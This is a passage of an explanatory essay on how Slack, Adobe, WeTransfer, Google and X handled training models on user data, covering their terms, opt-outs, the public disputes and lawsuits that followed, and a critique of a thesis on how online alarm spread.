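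Contract penalties would give a company a reason to keep its promise even when nobody is checking. A business customer could negotiate a fixed payment for any training on its data, so it would not have to prove how much it had lost. It would still have to prove that the training took place, so the contract would also need a right to audit. Consumers can rarely negotiate either term and depend on regulators, whose power to order a model deleted may deter a large company more than a fine the size of Amazon's.

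Users have to rely much less on a company's promises when a model runs on their own device. They can disconnect from the internet and see whether the model still works, or monitor the connection for files leaving the machine. Willison reported in December 2023 that he had just run Mixtral, a downloadable model, on his laptop, and that it was the first he had tried that seemed as good as ChatGPT's 3.5 version. Werdmuller considered local models far more trustworthy than someone else's service, though he noted that they do not solve the problems of bias and of how developers obtained the original training data. Willison did not want people to give up more powerful hosted models over fears that might prove unfounded.

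Some Slashdot commenters already encrypted their files before uploading them to Dropbox. Neither Dropbox nor OpenAI can read files encrypted this way, whatever the settings are, but Dropbox also cannot summarise the files or answer questions about them.

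## Slack: machine learning on workplace messages

In May 2024, users of the workplace chat service Slack protested because the company trained models on customer data. Many wrongly feared that it was feeding their conversations to a chatbot. By its own account, Slack was training the software that recommends channels (Slack's group conversations), ranks search results and suggests emoji.

HotHardware's *Users Freak Out As Slack Is Caught Snooping Messages To Train Its AI* traces the protest to a post on X by Corey Quinn, a commentator on cloud computing, about Slack's *Privacy Principles*. In the version then online, Slack wrote that to develop AI and machine-learning models, "our systems analyze Customer Data (e.g. messages, content, and files)". To keep a customer's data out of Slack's "global models", which serve every customer, an owner of the workspace (an organisation's own area of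 Slack) had to send an email with a set subject line and wait for confirmation.

The complaint soon spread to Hacker News. SecurityWeek's *User Outcry as Slack Scrapes Customer Data for AI Model Training* reports that company administrators were scrambling to opt out. Security chiefs told the magazine they were not surprised by the training, but thought customers should not have to do the work of opting out. ITPro's *Slack refutes claims that customer data is used to train AI models* quotes the engineer and writer Gergely Orosz calling it "unacceptable" that Slack included paying organisations by default. The Stack's *Slack privacy furore* reports that "numerous" users closed their workspaces, but gives no figure.

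Slack replied on X that it had machine-learning models for recommendations and search, and that customers could exclude their data from these models. Aaron Maurer, a Slack engineer, wrote on Threads that the company did not train large language models on user data, and admitted that the page needed updating. On 17 May Slack published a longer explanation and rewrote the principles. ITPro's headline is therefore overstated, because Slack denied training generative models on customer data but confirmed that it trained predictive ones.

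### What Slack trained

The only detailed account of these models comes from Slack. Its channel recommendations work roughly like this:

1. An outside model, which Slack has not trained on its customers' messages, compares the topics of different channels and produces numerical scores.
2. Slack's own model combines the scores with information about membership and activity, and suggests a channel.
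3. The user joins the channel or ignores the suggestion, and Slack's model learns from the result.

Only the third step is training. The first is processing, although that is when software looks most closely at what people are discussing.

Slack's search model similarly learns from data such as how often people have clicked on a message in their results and how many words the message shares with the query. For emoji suggestions, an outside model may classify a message as happy or sad, and Slack's model then picks an emoji that the same workspace often attaches to messages of that kind. Autocomplete draws its phrases from common public messages in the user's own workspace, but the algorithm that chooses among them learns from the suggestions people accept across all workspaces.

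Slack's generative product, Slack AI, was separate. Salesforce, which owns Slack, had launched it on 14 February as a paid add-on that summarised conversations and answered questions about them (Salesforce, 2024). It ran other developers' language models on servers that Slack rents from Amazon. According to Slack, the developers could not see any messages, and the models kept no data after a request. Customers therefore had to rely on fewer promises than Dropbox's users, whose files went to OpenAI, but they still had to trust Slack.

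### How strong the safeguards were

Slack said that it de-identified and aggregated the data, that technical controls kept the company from seeing the content, and that it did not build global models in a way that let them "learn, memorize, or be able to reproduce" customer data.

The claim about reproduction is the most convincing, because a model that ranks channels using only counts and scores has no sentences to repeat.

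In its explanation of 17 May, Slack wrote that its machine-learning models "never directly access the content of messages or files", while the principles still described systems that analyse both. These statements can both be true if one program reads a message and passes only a number to the model in training. The content still affects training indirectly, because some program has to read a message to count the words it shares with a query. Slack also said in the explanation that its predictive models did not use message content even from public channels. That is difficult to reconcile with an autocomplete feature that draws phrases from public messages. In the same post, Slack described autocomplete only as a way to fill in the names of people, channels and files.

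The word "learn" also has to be read narrowly. Slack warned customers who opted out that its global models would probably work slightly worse for them, because the models would no longer adapt to "any distinct patterns in your usage". The models must therefore have learned something about how particular teams worked, even if they did not learn what anyone had written.

In its confirmation email, Slack promised to remove, within a week, the "historical de-identified model training data" of teams that had opted out. A member of Future of Coding, an online community that uses Slack, posted the email in a thread titled *Slack wants to use users's conversation data for training its foundational models*. Slack could remove a team's data only if it still knew which team the data came from, so de-identification had presumably removed people's names but not every link to their organisation. That link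 is a privacy risk, but it also allowed customers to withdraw their data.

The Stack's *Slack is scraping your messages and files to train AI by default* quoted a privacy expert who had asked how Slack would remove data from models already trained on it. The email did not promise to do so, so Slack's opt-out had the same limit as Anthropic's. The data left in emoji and search models probably matters little, because those models hold so little about any one person.

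### Why an old page caused a new protest

Slack had been using machine learning since 2017 and had described the practice publicly for years. In *Slack AI Privacy Principles Generate Confusion and Consternation*, Adam Engst, who publishes TidBITS, a newsletter about Apple products, dates the first archived copy of Slack's privacy principles in the Wayback Machine to October 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

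Slack's *Privacy principles*, an early version of the page, already described analysing customer data, including messages and files, "to find patterns". Examples included showing engineers a bug emoji because other engineers used it, and recommending channel names that began with "#help-" because many companies had chosen them. The page mentioned neither artificial intelligence nor machine learning, and it offered no way to opt out. The Stack found from archived copies that, by October 2023, Slack had added the sentence that later caused the protest. It was online for more than six months before many people noticed.

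Customers had little chance of noticing sooner. The Stack, itself a Slack customer, did not recall receiving a clear notice. Slack's *Policy archives* list dated versions of its contracts and privacy policy back to 2013, but not of its privacy principles, so comparing versions of the principles required an outside archive.

Engst thinks the email requirement seemed unreasonable only once people associated the features with AI. Slack had probably never expected anyone to refuse emoji suggestions, so it didn't build a setting for that. By 2024, someone who saw the words "AI", "messages" and "train" on the same page was likely to think of ChatGPT. Slack had also begun selling a generative product three months earlier without mentioning it in the principles.

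Some users guessed at what Slack was doing with their data. The thread at Future of Coding began with a claim that Slack wanted conversations for its "foundational models", a term for the large models behind chatbots. One person on X complained of having to email Slack to stop it "selling your data", although the principles did not mention selling data. *Slack's Data Privacy* (2024), from Stanford University IT, told staff that a viral post had wrongly suggested Slack trained its generative service on customer data.

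In April, three Slack engineers had written in a blog post that the company did not train large language models on customer data, but people who read only the principles would not have seen this. Engst had criticised people in the dispute for overlooking Slack's plain statements about generative AI, then discovered that Slack had added those statements after the protest began, and apologised. He still thought Slack's failure to update the page was a minor fault and saw no attempt to deceive, since every example in the old version was predictive. That is a fair reading of Slack's intentions, but Slack had called them "a few examples", so the page did not limit the company to predictive uses.

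### Who can consent in a workplace

Slack's contract did permit it to train models on customer data. Slack (2024) had updated its Supplemental Terms, which form part of the Slack Terms, on 17 April. In them the customer "instructs" Salesforce to process its data for several purposes, the first of which is "to train models" for services available to that customer. The Stack was therefore not quite right when it reported that none of the four documents cited in the principles, including the Slack Terms, mentioned AI or machine learning. The clause's heading was "Search Optimization Authorization", so a reader looking for AI could easily miss it. The clause did not distinguish predictive from generative models, so Slack, like Zoom in 2023, had obtained a broader permission than it said it was using.

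The customer who gives this instruction is the organisation that sets up the workspace. Under Slack's *Main Services Agreement* (2023), people the customer invites accept a separate set of user terms. Slack's *Data management* page describes the customer as the owner of everything people submit to the workspace. Employees who want a copy of their own messages have to ask the workspace's primary owner, according to another version of Slack's *Data Management* page. heise online's *AI training with messages* explained that individual users could not opt out themselves, and that the request had to come from whoever was responsible for the paying organisation.

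There is a practical case for letting the employer decide. Work messages are business records, the employer is legally responsible for them, and it is hard to apply ten colleagues' separate choices to a conversation they share. The employer also has reason to be careful, since it wants to protect its plans and its clients' secrets. But it has much less reason than its employees to worry about personal messages, such as a direct message in which someone tells a colleague about an illness or complains about a manager.

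The Stack quoted guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator that consent "requires a positive opt-in". By that standard, a workspace owner's silence was not consent, and still less was it consent from the staff. Slack's contract, however, does not depend on this kind of consent. It treats training as an instruction from the customer, which leaves the employer to justify the practice to its employees, most of whom would not know about it. Atlassian, another maker of office software, raised the same problem in 2026 with its policy on workplace data.

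People outside the company have even less say. Slack Connect lets two organisations, such as an advertising agency and its client, share a channel. If one of them uses its own encryption keys, those keys cover only messages from its own members. But if the agency exports the channel, the export includes the client's messages and the senders' display names.

The privacy principles do not explain how opting out applies to a shared channel. They cover customer data "on your workspace", but a message from the client appears in both workspaces. If the client has opted out and the agency has not, either the sender's choice or the agency's default might decide whether Slack can use the message. Following the sender's choice would be more protective and would match the rule for encryption, but it would not help a freelancer who joins the agency's workspace as a guest and has no workspace to opt out.

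A single administrator can also protect everyone in a workspace by opting out. In the Future of Coding community, an administrator did so as soon as a member recommended it.

### The rewritten principles and Slack's policy in 2026

The new version of Slack's *Privacy Principles* resolved the main misunderstanding. Slack stated that it did not develop generative models using customer data, specified that it analyzed messages and files for "non-generative" models, and added a section on Slack AI. Slack did not change the training, the default or the email address for opting out. Neowin's *No, we don't train our AI on your messages, Slack defends* reports that some users were still angry about the default and the lack of a simple switch.

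Slack defended the default by pointing to its safeguards. It said that one customer opting out would make little difference, but that the models would get worse as more did. Engst doubted that sending an email was harder than finding a switch among Slack's many settings. But a switch would let an owner check whether the workspace was still contributing data without having to find an emailed reply in someone's inbox.

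| Version of the principles | What Slack developed by analysing customer data | How to refuse | Training generative models on customer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, before any mention of AI | Product improvements based on patterns | No method given | Not mentioned |
| October 2023 to May 2024 | "AI/ML models" | Email from an owner | Not mentioned |
| From 17 May 2024 | "Non-generative AI/ML models" | Email from an owner | Ruled out |
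| 2026 | "Predictive models" | Email from an owner | Only if the customer opts in |

The default was still in place in 2026. Slack also weakened some of its promises in that year's version of its *Privacy Principles*. It no longer said that global models could not "learn" or "memorize" customer data, only that they could not reproduce it. It also replaced a statement that its search models did not learn from the text of queries and results with one that the models could not reproduce that text. Slack may have been correcting promises that were too strong, or it may have wanted to allow models that learn more from text.

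Slack's other pages from 2026 are not fully consistent. In a guide to its features, Slack stated that it trained none of its global predictive models on customer data, which it defined as messages, files, transcripts and objects such as channels. It counted clicks and other usage information separately. If that is correct, the models learn only from a kind of metadata, and the opt-out for customer data excludes nothing. Yet the principles still describe analysing messages and files to develop these models. Slack (2026) also kept the customer's instruction "to train models" in the terms it updated on 27 February, now under a heading that mentions artificial intelligence.

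Slack's statements on generative AI also differ. In its *AI Principles*, Slack promises that it never trains large language models on customer data, but its privacy principles allow this with the customer's "affirmative opt-in consent". An employer could therefore consent on behalf of its staff, if Slack ever asked. By 2026, paid subscriptions included Slack's generative features, which administrators could turn on or off in the settings, but they still had to send an email to opt out of predictive training.

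## Adobe, WeTransfer and Gmail: text read as permission to train

Slack did train models on its users' data, but not the kind of models they thought. In three later disputes, Adobe, WeTransfer and Google denied training the models users had in mind and said people had misread a notice, a contract or a setting. Adobe's notice was vague, and WeTransfer's contract did grant the permission its users feared. The reports about Gmail misdescribed settings that had existed for years.

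### Adobe's pop-up

In early June 2024, people who opened Photoshop and other Adobe programs found a pop-up asking them to accept revised terms. Adobe wrote in the pop-up that it might access their content "through both automated and manual methods, such as for content review", according to AppleInsider's *Adobe's new terms of service unacceptably gives them access*. The pop-up gave no reason for the access, and users had to agree before they could continue working. Adobe had made the change on 17 February, but few people noticed until the company asked them to accept it, according to Thacker's (2024) *Adobe updates its Terms of Use following artist backlash*.

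Many artists and designers connected Adobe's terms with Firefly, the image generator built into Photoshop. AppleInsider warned that Adobe could "suck up your art" for its generative tools. A designer quoted by CMSWire told anyone who handled confidential files for clients to cancel their subscription and delete the software.

Adobe published an explanation on 6 June that showed the old and new wording side by side. It said the new wording was meant to clarify how it moderates content, which now involved more human reviewers. Its software screens files on Adobe's servers for child sexual abuse material, spam and phishing, and a person may look at what the software flags. In the post, as reproduced by Broadcast, Adobe also said it needs access to run cloud features such as Remove Background, and repeated that it did not train Firefly on customers' work.

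The same post gave sceptics reasons for suspicion. Adobe described its licence as covering access for "operating or improving the services and software", as quoted in TechRadar's *Adobe made a small change to its terms and conditions*. Firefly is one of Adobe's services, so training it could count as improving them. Adobe also directed readers who wanted to control how their content was used to a help page on machine learning.

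The complaints continued, and on 10 June Scott Belsky, Adobe's chief strategy officer, and Dana Rao, its general counsel, promised new terms in a second post, according to PetaPixel's *Adobe Revising Terms of Use to Clarify Content Licensing, AI, and Privacy* (2024). They conceded that Adobe "should have modernized our Terms of Use sooner", as quoted in Malwarebytes' *Adobe clarifies Terms of Service change* (2024).

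Adobe published the rewritten terms on 18 June. It promised not to train generative models on customers' content, whether on their devices or in its cloud, except for pictures they submit to Adobe Stock, its marketplace for licensed images. Customers can also ask Adobe to train a custom model on their own work. The promise appears in the binding text as well as in the plain-English summaries beside the clauses, which Adobe warned were not binding. It remains in the version of Adobe's *General Terms of Use* (2025) published that October.

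Users had misread the pop-up as permission to train AI on their work. Adobe had changed its wording on moderation, and critics relied on that wording, not on evidence that Adobe had trained Firefly on private files. Adobe had previously denied such training, but its contract did not prohibit it. Belsky acknowledged this in PetaPixel's *Adobe’s Terms of Use Controversy Provided an Opportunity to Improve* (2024), calling users "justifiably concerned" while maintaining that their fears about Firefly were unfounded.

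The worry about confidential work was more justified. An Adobe reviewer may open a flagged file stored in the cloud, even if the designer has promised a client that nobody else will see it. Adobe says it does not scan or review files that stay on the designer's computer.

The new terms also left in place a practice that had drawn few protests. By default, Adobe analyses cloud files to learn how people use its products, looking at things like file types and structure. Users can opt out, except in beta versions, where they have to uninstall the software to avoid it. PetaPixel reports that Adobe uses some customer data to train certain opt-in pre-release features. Adobe's ban covers only generative models, as Slack's did.

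### What Adobe trained Firefly on

Adobe says in its *Commitments to creators* that it trained Firefly on licensed content, such as Adobe Stock, and on works whose copyright has expired. It also says it trains only on content it has permission to use.

Adobe did not ask Adobe Stock contributors for explicit consent before training on the pictures they had uploaded to sell, according to a VentureBeat report cited by Thacker. Contributors receive a bonus payment but cannot opt out. No private files were involved, because the pictures were already on sale. Still, a Photoshop user who feared that Adobe would stretch a general licence to cover AI could point to how it had treated these contributors.

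### WeTransfer's clause 6.3

WeTransfer, a Dutch service for sending files too large for email, told its users about new terms in July 2025. The photographer Dunja Đuđić recalls in *WeTransfer New ToS Cause an Uproar* receiving the email on 13 July and giving it little attention. Within days, artists were sharing screenshots of clause 6.3.

The 23 June version of WeTransfer's *Terms of Service* (2025) granted the company a licence over users' files for several purposes, one of which was improving "machine learning models that enhance our content moderation process". A moderation model sorts files into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so it is normally predictive, not generative. But WeTransfer introduced this purpose with the word "including", so it was only an example. The licence extended to "new technologies or services" and to commercialising them. It also let WeTransfer prepare derivative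 works (new works based on a user's file) without paying the user. Read literally, and subject to WeTransfer's privacy policy, the licence could have covered training an image generator on customers' photographs.

| Terms dated | Licence | Some of what it covered | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2024 | "unlimited, worldwide, royalty-free, sublicensable, and transferable" | Storing, scanning, publishing and editing files; derivative works | Not mentioned in the licence |
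| 23 June 2025 | "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, transferable, sub-licensable" | "operating, developing, commercializing, and improving the Service or new technologies or services" | Models for content moderation |
| 15 July 2025 | "royalty-free" | "operating, developing, and improving the Service" | Not mentioned |

WeTransfer replaced the clause on 15 July. It said it had mentioned machine learning in case it later used AI for moderation, a feature that "hasn't been built or deployed in practice" (The Next Web, *How WeTransfer reignited fears about training AI on user data*, 2025). A spokesperson said the company had never used customers' content to develop or test AI models, even internally, according to the press report preserved in News Sniffer's *WeTransfer says user content will not be used to train AI*.

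WeTransfer withdrew the disputed clause before 8 August, when it would have taken effect for existing users. The clause applied to new users immediately, so anyone who signed up while that version of the terms was online had presumably accepted it.

WeTransfer also said that its licence had not changed in substance, which was partly true. Yavuz (2025) quotes the older licence in *As artists rage over changes to WeTransfer's terms of service* and finds that it already gave the company sweeping rights, which most users had not known or cared about. But in its summary introducing those older terms, preserved in TooLongDidntRead's *Terms of Service* (2026), WeTransfer had said it would do only "what's needed for our services to work properly". A licence to commercialise new technologies went well beyond that.

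WeTransfer's users were therefore largely right about the text, but some mistook permission to train AI for a plan to do so. Malwarebytes' *WeTransfer walks back clause that said it would train AI* (2025) has the same mistake in its headline, though its text more accurately describes the clause as allowing training.

The replacement clause in WeTransfer's *Terms of Service* (2025), revised on 15 July, was much narrower but did not forbid training. Building a moderation model from customers' files could still count as "improving the Service". Yavuz objected that WeTransfer was still claiming a right to use anything that people sent. At that stage WeTransfer made its denial in a blog post and statements to the press, as Zoom had at first. By August 2026 it had put the sentence "Your content isn't used to train AI" at the top of its terms page, above the numbered clauses. The sentence describes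 current practice and does not rule out training in the future.

WeTransfer's *Why do we moderate content* describes "automated moderation technology" that works alongside human moderators. In it, the company also repeats that it does not train models on users' content. Both statements can be true, because software can check a file against a list of known illegal images, or run a model someone else trained, without being trained on the file.

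### Why creative professionals objected most

People who sell pictures, stories or designs have more to lose from training than people who only store files. They worry about competition as well as exposure of their private files, since a model trained on an illustrator's work could produce images in a similar style for the illustrator's own clients. WeTransfer's clause added to this worry by stating that users would receive no compensation. The children's author Sarah McIntyre and the comedian Matt Lieb were among those who protested. The same concern had already led some artists to leave X in late 2024.

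Creative work is also often valuable because it is scarce or secret. Yavuz, a photographer, had used WeTransfer to send a printer a photograph for a private collection, and imagined the collector finding a variant of this supposedly unique work in a WeTransfer advertisement. Designers handle unreleased products under confidentiality agreements, and accepting a broad licence might breach them. Adobe acknowledged this by ruling out generative training on "your or your customers' content" in its new terms.

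The legal terms in licences cause further alarm. A company needs the right to make "derivative works" before it can shrink a photograph into a thumbnail, and the right to "publicly display" work before it can show a portfolio that the artist has chosen to publish. Artists know these as rights that publishers pay for. Adobe now gives an everyday example beside each term, which makes the licence's limits much easier to judge.

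Yavuz found part of the outrage inconsistent, because artists had tolerated equally broad terms for years and objected only once companies mentioned AI. But artists could reasonably object more to AI training than to other uses of their work. An artist whose photograph appeared in a company's advertisement without permission would probably hear about it and could complain. If the company had trained a model on the photograph, the artist might never know, and the model could keep producing substitutes indefinitely.

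The companies' history with artists mattered too. WeTransfer had marketed itself as a friend of the creative community, so its users felt betrayed. Adobe had angered many customers years earlier by moving its software to subscriptions. Two days before it published its new terms, the US Department of Justice sued it over how it sold those subscriptions. Thacker counted more than 500 replies to Adobe's announcement of the new terms, most negative. Some people thought the change had come too late, and others did not believe Adobe, as had happened with Dropbox's denial six months earlier. Many of these customers depended on Photoshop for their income, and the pop-up had stopped them working until they agreed.

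### Gmail's smart features

The alarm over Gmail began with a setting and spread far beyond artists. On 20 November 2025 Dave Jones, a technology YouTuber, warned on X that Gmail had "automatically OPTED IN" its users to letting it access their private messages and attachments. The post reached 7.9 million viewers, according to PPC Land's *Gmail denies changing AI data settings amid user privacy backlash*. Malwarebytes, a security company, published an article on the same subject that day. Windows Report picked up the story from Malwarebytes in *Google is Quietly Letting Gmail Read Your Emails for AI Training*, telling readers that Google was analysing their emails to train its AI models.

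Google replied on X the next evening that it had not changed anyone's settings, that "smart features" had existed for many years, and that it did not use Gmail content to train Gemini, its generative model. BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models* reproduced the statement in full.

Smart features include suggesting the next words of an email, adding a flight from a confirmation message to the calendar, and letting Gemini answer questions about a person's files. They require software to read email, but reading it to produce a suggestion is processing, not training. Google had recently reworded the settings and split one of them in two. It said in its announcement that the update did not change how it handled data, and that the new settings gave users more control.

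Malwarebytes corrected its article on 22 November. In the revised version, *Gmail can read your emails and attachments* (2025), the company admitted that it had contributed to "a perfect storm of misunderstanding" and said that Google's documents did not support the claim about training. It blamed Google's vague language and the association of the word "smart" with AI. The correction was prompt and candid but incomplete, because the company left in its advice to switch off both sets of controls "or AI training may continue".

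Jones's complaint about consent was stronger than the claim about training. Google's help page lists the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as the places where smart features are off by default. People elsewhere could therefore have found the features on without having chosen them, even if Google had not changed any settings that month. 9to5Google considered Google's statement fairly direct but thought the word "misleading" left some room for other concerns.

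The help page also says that when smart features are on, Google may use people's data "to improve these features". Google says aggregated Gmail data helped it develop Smart Compose, which suggests text as a person types. If someone turns the features off, Google stops using their data for further improvement, but "learnings" from earlier use may remain. A trained model likewise keeps what it learned from data that is no longer used, but Google does not explain whether these learnings are held in a model.

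Google had stated in its published commitments that it did not train Gemini's general models on Gmail, but had not explained there exactly what "improve" involved. It responded to the alarm with a denial, whereas Adobe and WeTransfer had rewritten their terms. In April 2026, its promise still covered only generative models outside the service, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s Workspace Intelligence promises privacy while running on your data* (2026).

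### The lawsuit against Google

A lawsuit filed shortly before Jones's post had added to the alarm. In *Thele v. Google*, a proposed class action in California, two users accused Google of turning Gemini on by default in Gmail and in its chat and video-call services. They alleged that Google used it to "access and exploit" people's entire history of private communications (Insurance Journal, 2025). They relied mainly on a 1967 California law against secretly recording confidential conversations. Their central accusation was that Gemini had tracked messages without consent, which could be unlawful whether or not Google trained a model on them.

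Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case on 7 July 2026. The plaintiffs had described what Gemini could do with their accounts but had not identified any of their own data that it had accessed or used. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the plaintiffs had not noticed any effect, such as targeted advertisements or personalised suggestions. According to Vivian Wen, a litigation lawyer writing on the blog Inside Class Actions, they also could not obtain an order against future tracking, because they could remove the risk by turning the feature off.

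This standard is hard for users to meet, because Google holds the records of what Gemini has read. It is even harder for someone who suspects secret training, since training might never produce an effect they could recognise as coming from their own data.

The judge gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend their claims. MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on 18 August that they had filed a new complaint accusing Google of secretly enabling Gemini to scan emails, messages and video chats while presenting the feature as opt-in. Google has denied any wrongdoing.

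## X and LinkedIn: training switched on by default

Adobe, WeTransfer and Google all denied the training that their users feared. X (formerly Twitter) and Microsoft's LinkedIn did train generative models on what people posted. Both turned the permission on by default, and users learned of it by finding a switch in their settings. Most of the material was public, so people objected more to the new use of what they had written for other readers than to its exposure.

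### The Grok setting

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies. On 26 July 2024, the X user @EasyBakedOven posted a warning that X was using people's posts to train Grok unless they turned off a setting. Most people seem to have learned of the setting from that post, according to *Twitter's AI plans hit with 9 more GDPR complaints*, published by the Austrian privacy group noyb.

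Users could turn the setting off on X's website but not in its app. MacRumors' *X Training Grok AI On Tweets Without Notifying Users* (2024) compared two versions of X's help page. On 27 June the page mentioned training only on people's interactions with Grok, but a month later it also listed their posts. X did not tell users about the change. Fortune (2024) pointed out that only paying subscribers could use Grok at the time, although X trained it on everyone's public posts.

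X replied from its safety account that all users could "control whether their public posts can be used to train Grok". According to TechSpot, it did not say when it had begun collecting the data. TechSpot also quoted a protester's claim that "everything you do on Twitter" was going into Grok, which was an exaggeration, since the setting covered posts and conversations with Grok.

Some people were unmoved. The most popular comment under the MacRumors article joked that it would be hard to find a worse set of data for training an AI. Another reader said they would "just assume" that the company used people's data for all sorts of things. X's users had less reason than Slack's to expect confidentiality, since anyone who posts publicly expects strangers to read and quote the post, but they had no reason to expect X to change how it used old posts without notice.

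### The Irish court case

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X for the European Union. It had questioned the company for months about its plans and said the rollout "surprised" it, according to The Decoder (2024). In August it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order against X, using a power it had never used before. On 8 August, X agreed to suspend its use of Europeans' public posts that it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the regulator's *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

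Sources disagree about when X's users could first opt out. Engadget's *X won't train Grok on EU users' public posts* says X had offered an opt-out since May. X told the Swiss regulator it introduced the opt-out on 16 July, according to the FDPIC's *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter* (2025). The July date fits better with the remarks of the Irish judge, Leonie Reynolds, who said X introduced protective measures only months after the processing began and did not extend them to all users at once. If the July date is right, X used Europeans' posts for about ten weeks before anyone could opt out.

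noyb filed complaints in nine countries on behalf of what it said were more than 60 million affected users. It accused the Irish regulator of arguing about protective measures and avoiding the central issue, which was whether X could train on personal data without consent. X relied on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent and that Meta also used.

The case ended on 4 September, when X gave the court a permanent undertaking. Engadget reported that X would permanently avoid training Grok on EU users' public posts. The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024) describes a much narrower promise to delete the data from 7 May to 1 August and not process it. X's lawyer said the company had already deleted the data, and X denied breaking the law.

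Later events support the narrower reading. In March 2025 the Swiss regulator noted that X also offered its opt-out in the EU, which would have had no purpose if X had stopped training on Europeans' posts. In April the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully used those posts to train Grok.

As The Irish Times reported it, the undertaking also covered only the stored data, not any model already trained on it. The judge understood from a letter in the case that X was using the posts to train an early version of Grok, and noyb asked what had happened to the data already in the system. Neither the regulator nor X announced that X had retrained or deleted a model.

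### The terms of November 2024

On 16 October 2024 X announced new terms of service that would take effect on 15 November. The licence users gave X over their content now covered "training of our machine learning and artificial intelligence models, whether generative or another type", as Social Media Today quoted it. Anyone who kept using X after 15 November accepted the terms.

X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2024) called its changes on AI "clarifications". That was a fair description of what X was doing, because it had been training on posts since May. Zoom and WeTransfer, by contrast, had obtained permission for something they said they had not done. X's new terms confirmed an existing practice and made it harder for users to dispute it as a breach of contract.

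Tech.co's *Musk Sneaks in X AI Training Clause…and No, You Can't Opt Out* said that users could no longer opt out, while ABC 17 News said only that it was unclear whether they could. The opt-out had survived, as X's announcement linked to instructions for controlling whether it used a person's data to train Grok. But the setting covered only Grok, while the licence covered any of X's models and did not mention an opt-out. X could therefore change or remove the setting and still have permission to train, the same weakness that lawyers had found in Zoom's first rewrite.

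The same terms gave people other reasons to object. Users outside Europe would have to bring lawsuits in Texas. Anyone who broke the terms to view more than a million posts in a day would owe X $15,000. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, said this clause would stifle independent research.

### How alarm spreads

The most detailed study of the reaction to these terms is Liu's 2026 master's thesis at Boston University, *How Do Terms of Service Influence Social Media Users Dynamics*. Liu uses the theory of the social amplification of risk, which Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed in 1988 to explain why dangers of similar size can cause very different levels of public concern.

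According to the theory, people mostly learn about a danger from others, such as newspapers, campaign groups or friends, who interpret the news and pass it on. These sources can make the danger seem larger by repeating the news, choosing frightening words or tying it to an older grievance, or smaller by ignoring the news or adding qualifications. The alarm then has further effects, such as lost customers, lawsuits and new regulations, which are called ripples in the theory.

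The Grok setting went through both stages. For more than two months almost nobody passed on the news that X was training on posts, and then a single post reached a large audience within a day. The theory applies whether or not the alarm is justified, since people can amplify a real danger, as X's users did, or a mistaken claim, as happened with Gmail.

### What Liu measured

Liu searched X for posts about the terms, privacy and AI after the October announcement, and sorted the accounts into groups. The appendix lists 15 creators (mostly artists), six news accounts, five scholars and two developers. After dropping accounts that had disappeared or that exceeded the limits on data collection, Liu kept 24. Liu compared these with accounts that posted about sport and did not discuss privacy.

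The study covers three periods of about a month each: before the announcement, between the announcement and the date the terms took effect, and after that date.

| Accounts | 15 September to 15 October | 16 October to 15 November | 16 November to 15 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-sensitive | 2,038 posts | 3,336 posts | 2,148 posts |
| Comparison | 99 posts | 120 posts | 105 posts |

Liu gave each post an anxiety score in four steps:

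1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the post from −1 (not anxious at all) to +1 (extremely anxious).
2. Software scored the post against a list of anxious words and phrases, which Liu had compiled by reading users' posts.
3. A formula converted the word-list score to the same scale by doubling it and subtracting 1.
4. The final score was 0.6 times the model's rating plus 0.4 times the converted word-list score.

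Suppose the model rates a post at 0.5 and the post contains none of the listed words. The word-list score of 0 becomes −1, so the final score is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. If the word-list score were 0.8 instead, it would become 0.6, and the final score would be 0.3 + 0.24 = 0.54.

Liu found that posts about the risks to privacy and ownership received 3.77 times as much engagement on average as other posts, counting replies, quotations and reposts. The ratio was 30 among news accounts and about 20 among creators, although only about 4.6% of creators' posts concerned these risks. Scholars and developers also discussed the subject fairly often, but their posts about it received little extra engagement. In the theory's terms, creators and news accounts amplified the danger, while scholars and developers did not.

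Posts with moderate anxiety scores, between 0.3 and 0.6, attracted the most replies and quotations, nearly four times as many as posts that scored below 0.3. The numbers fell again above 0.6. Liu suggests that moderately anxious posts are emotional enough to attract attention but not so distressed that they put readers off.

Creators posted most in early November, at about 140 posts a day, and then posted less than they had before the announcement. They also wrote about 75% of the posts announcing plans to leave X. Only about 20% of those who said they were leaving stopped posting altogether. The rest cut back for a while or soon resumed.

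### How far the findings hold

The sample is too small for most of these comparisons. Everything Liu reports about developers comes from at most two accounts. The final sample had only 24 accounts, so a fifth of the people who said they were leaving can be no more than four or five. When only one post in twenty is about a subject, a few viral ones can raise the average enormously, so creators' ratio of 20 may reflect a handful of popular posts.

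Liu selected the accounts because they had posted about the terms, which partly explains why they posted more about privacy after the announcement than before. The sample can't be used to estimate how common the worry was among X's users generally.

The automated scoring has a similar problem. Liu's list of anxious words includes "scraping", "harvesting" and "repurposed", which are ordinary terms for collecting data to train AI, so a lawyer who calmly explained the new clause could get a high anxiety score. As the worked example shows, vocabulary alone could move a post from a negative score into the range where Liu found the most engagement. Liu does not describe checking the scores against human readers' judgement.

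In a separate part of the thesis, Liu compares three versions of X's terms and finds that statements hostile to users' ownership dominated the October 2024 version. Liu had a language model label each sentence, with instructions to apply the negative label to "the new ToS which reduce user control or ownership". Liu therefore assumed much of what the comparison was meant to discover.

Another difficulty, which Liu does not mention, is that the United States held a presidential election on 5 November 2024, between the announcement of the terms and the date they took effect. Musk had campaigned for the winner, Donald Trump, and many people left X for its rival Bluesky in the following weeks because of Musk's politics. Creators' busiest days fell in early November, closer to the election than to the announcement. Liu identified people who meant to leave by searching for words such as "leaving"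 and the names of rival networks, which would also have caught people leaving over the election. The comparison group could have helped separate the two causes, but it consisted of sports accounts and posted only about a hundred times a month.

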